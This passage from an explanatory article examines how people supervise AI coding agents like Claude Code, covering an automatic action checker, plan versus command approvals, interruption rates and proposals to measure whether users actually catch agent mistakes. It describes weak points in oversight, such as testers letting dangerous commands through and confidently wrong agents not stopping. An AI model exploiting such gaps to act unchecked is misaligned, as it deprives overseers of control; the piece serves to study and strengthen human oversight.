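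In August, Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This event-triggered hand-back returns the job to users, who did much worse at it than the checker. Three blocks in a row might put a user on guard, though the trial didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewing one important change may be easier than reviewing the fiftieth routine command, but the testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session.

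People seem to engage more with plans than with individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. A plan is easier to judge without reading code, and it depends on what the user wants, which the user knows best. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, finds that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This division resembles complementary coupling, except that the agent's part is not reliable enough for people to ignore.

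### Stepping in when needed

Well before the default changed, many experienced users had stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

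Anthropic interprets this as people switching strategy, from vetting each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, this is adaptable automation, and partly adaptive too, since the agent can stop and ask. Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and on hard tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to stop, so the user still has to catch those errors.

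The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since users who have turned approvals off can no longer object by refusing a command and can only interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a message from a novice at the task set off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by the same amount, interruptions per 100 actions fall from 1 to 0.75 with experience, even though interruptions per turn nearly double.

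Most interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already has enough help to carry on alone. The figures compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

Experts get better results while delegating more. Sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as intermediate or above ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. A session counted as a verified success if it met its goal and left hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. A session in which a complacent user approved faulty code could therefore count as a success.

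Stepping in late does less harm when the user can undo the work, as programmers usually can with code. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible. That is still nearly one in every 100 actions, and a single message can set off more than 100.

Giving up approval of every command probably loses little, since the testers caught so few dangerous ones that way. It is much less certain that watching the agent and interrupting it catches more. How often users interrupt doesn't show whether they are supervising the agent. Suppose two users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, and each user's agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of those 100 turns. One user might interrupt 8 of the 10 bad turns and 1 good one, while the other interrupts 1 bad turn and 8 that were merely slow.

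To tell them apart, researchers need to know what happened in the turns that nobody interrupted. They could have independent reviewers grade a random sample of those turns for mistakes, or plant harmless faults and record whether users stop the agent in time. Following the same people for months would show whether they catch fewer faults as their trust grows. It would help even more to randomly assign some users to approve commands, some to approve only plans, and some to do part of the coding themselves each week.

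Asking users how much control they feel they have would not show how much they actually have. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, had 37 people supervise an agent either through a chat or through a screen that listed the results they wanted and the records that had to stay unchanged. People trusted the agent more with the screen and felt better able to recover from mistakes, although the researchers had replayed the agent's work so that the outcomes were the same either way.
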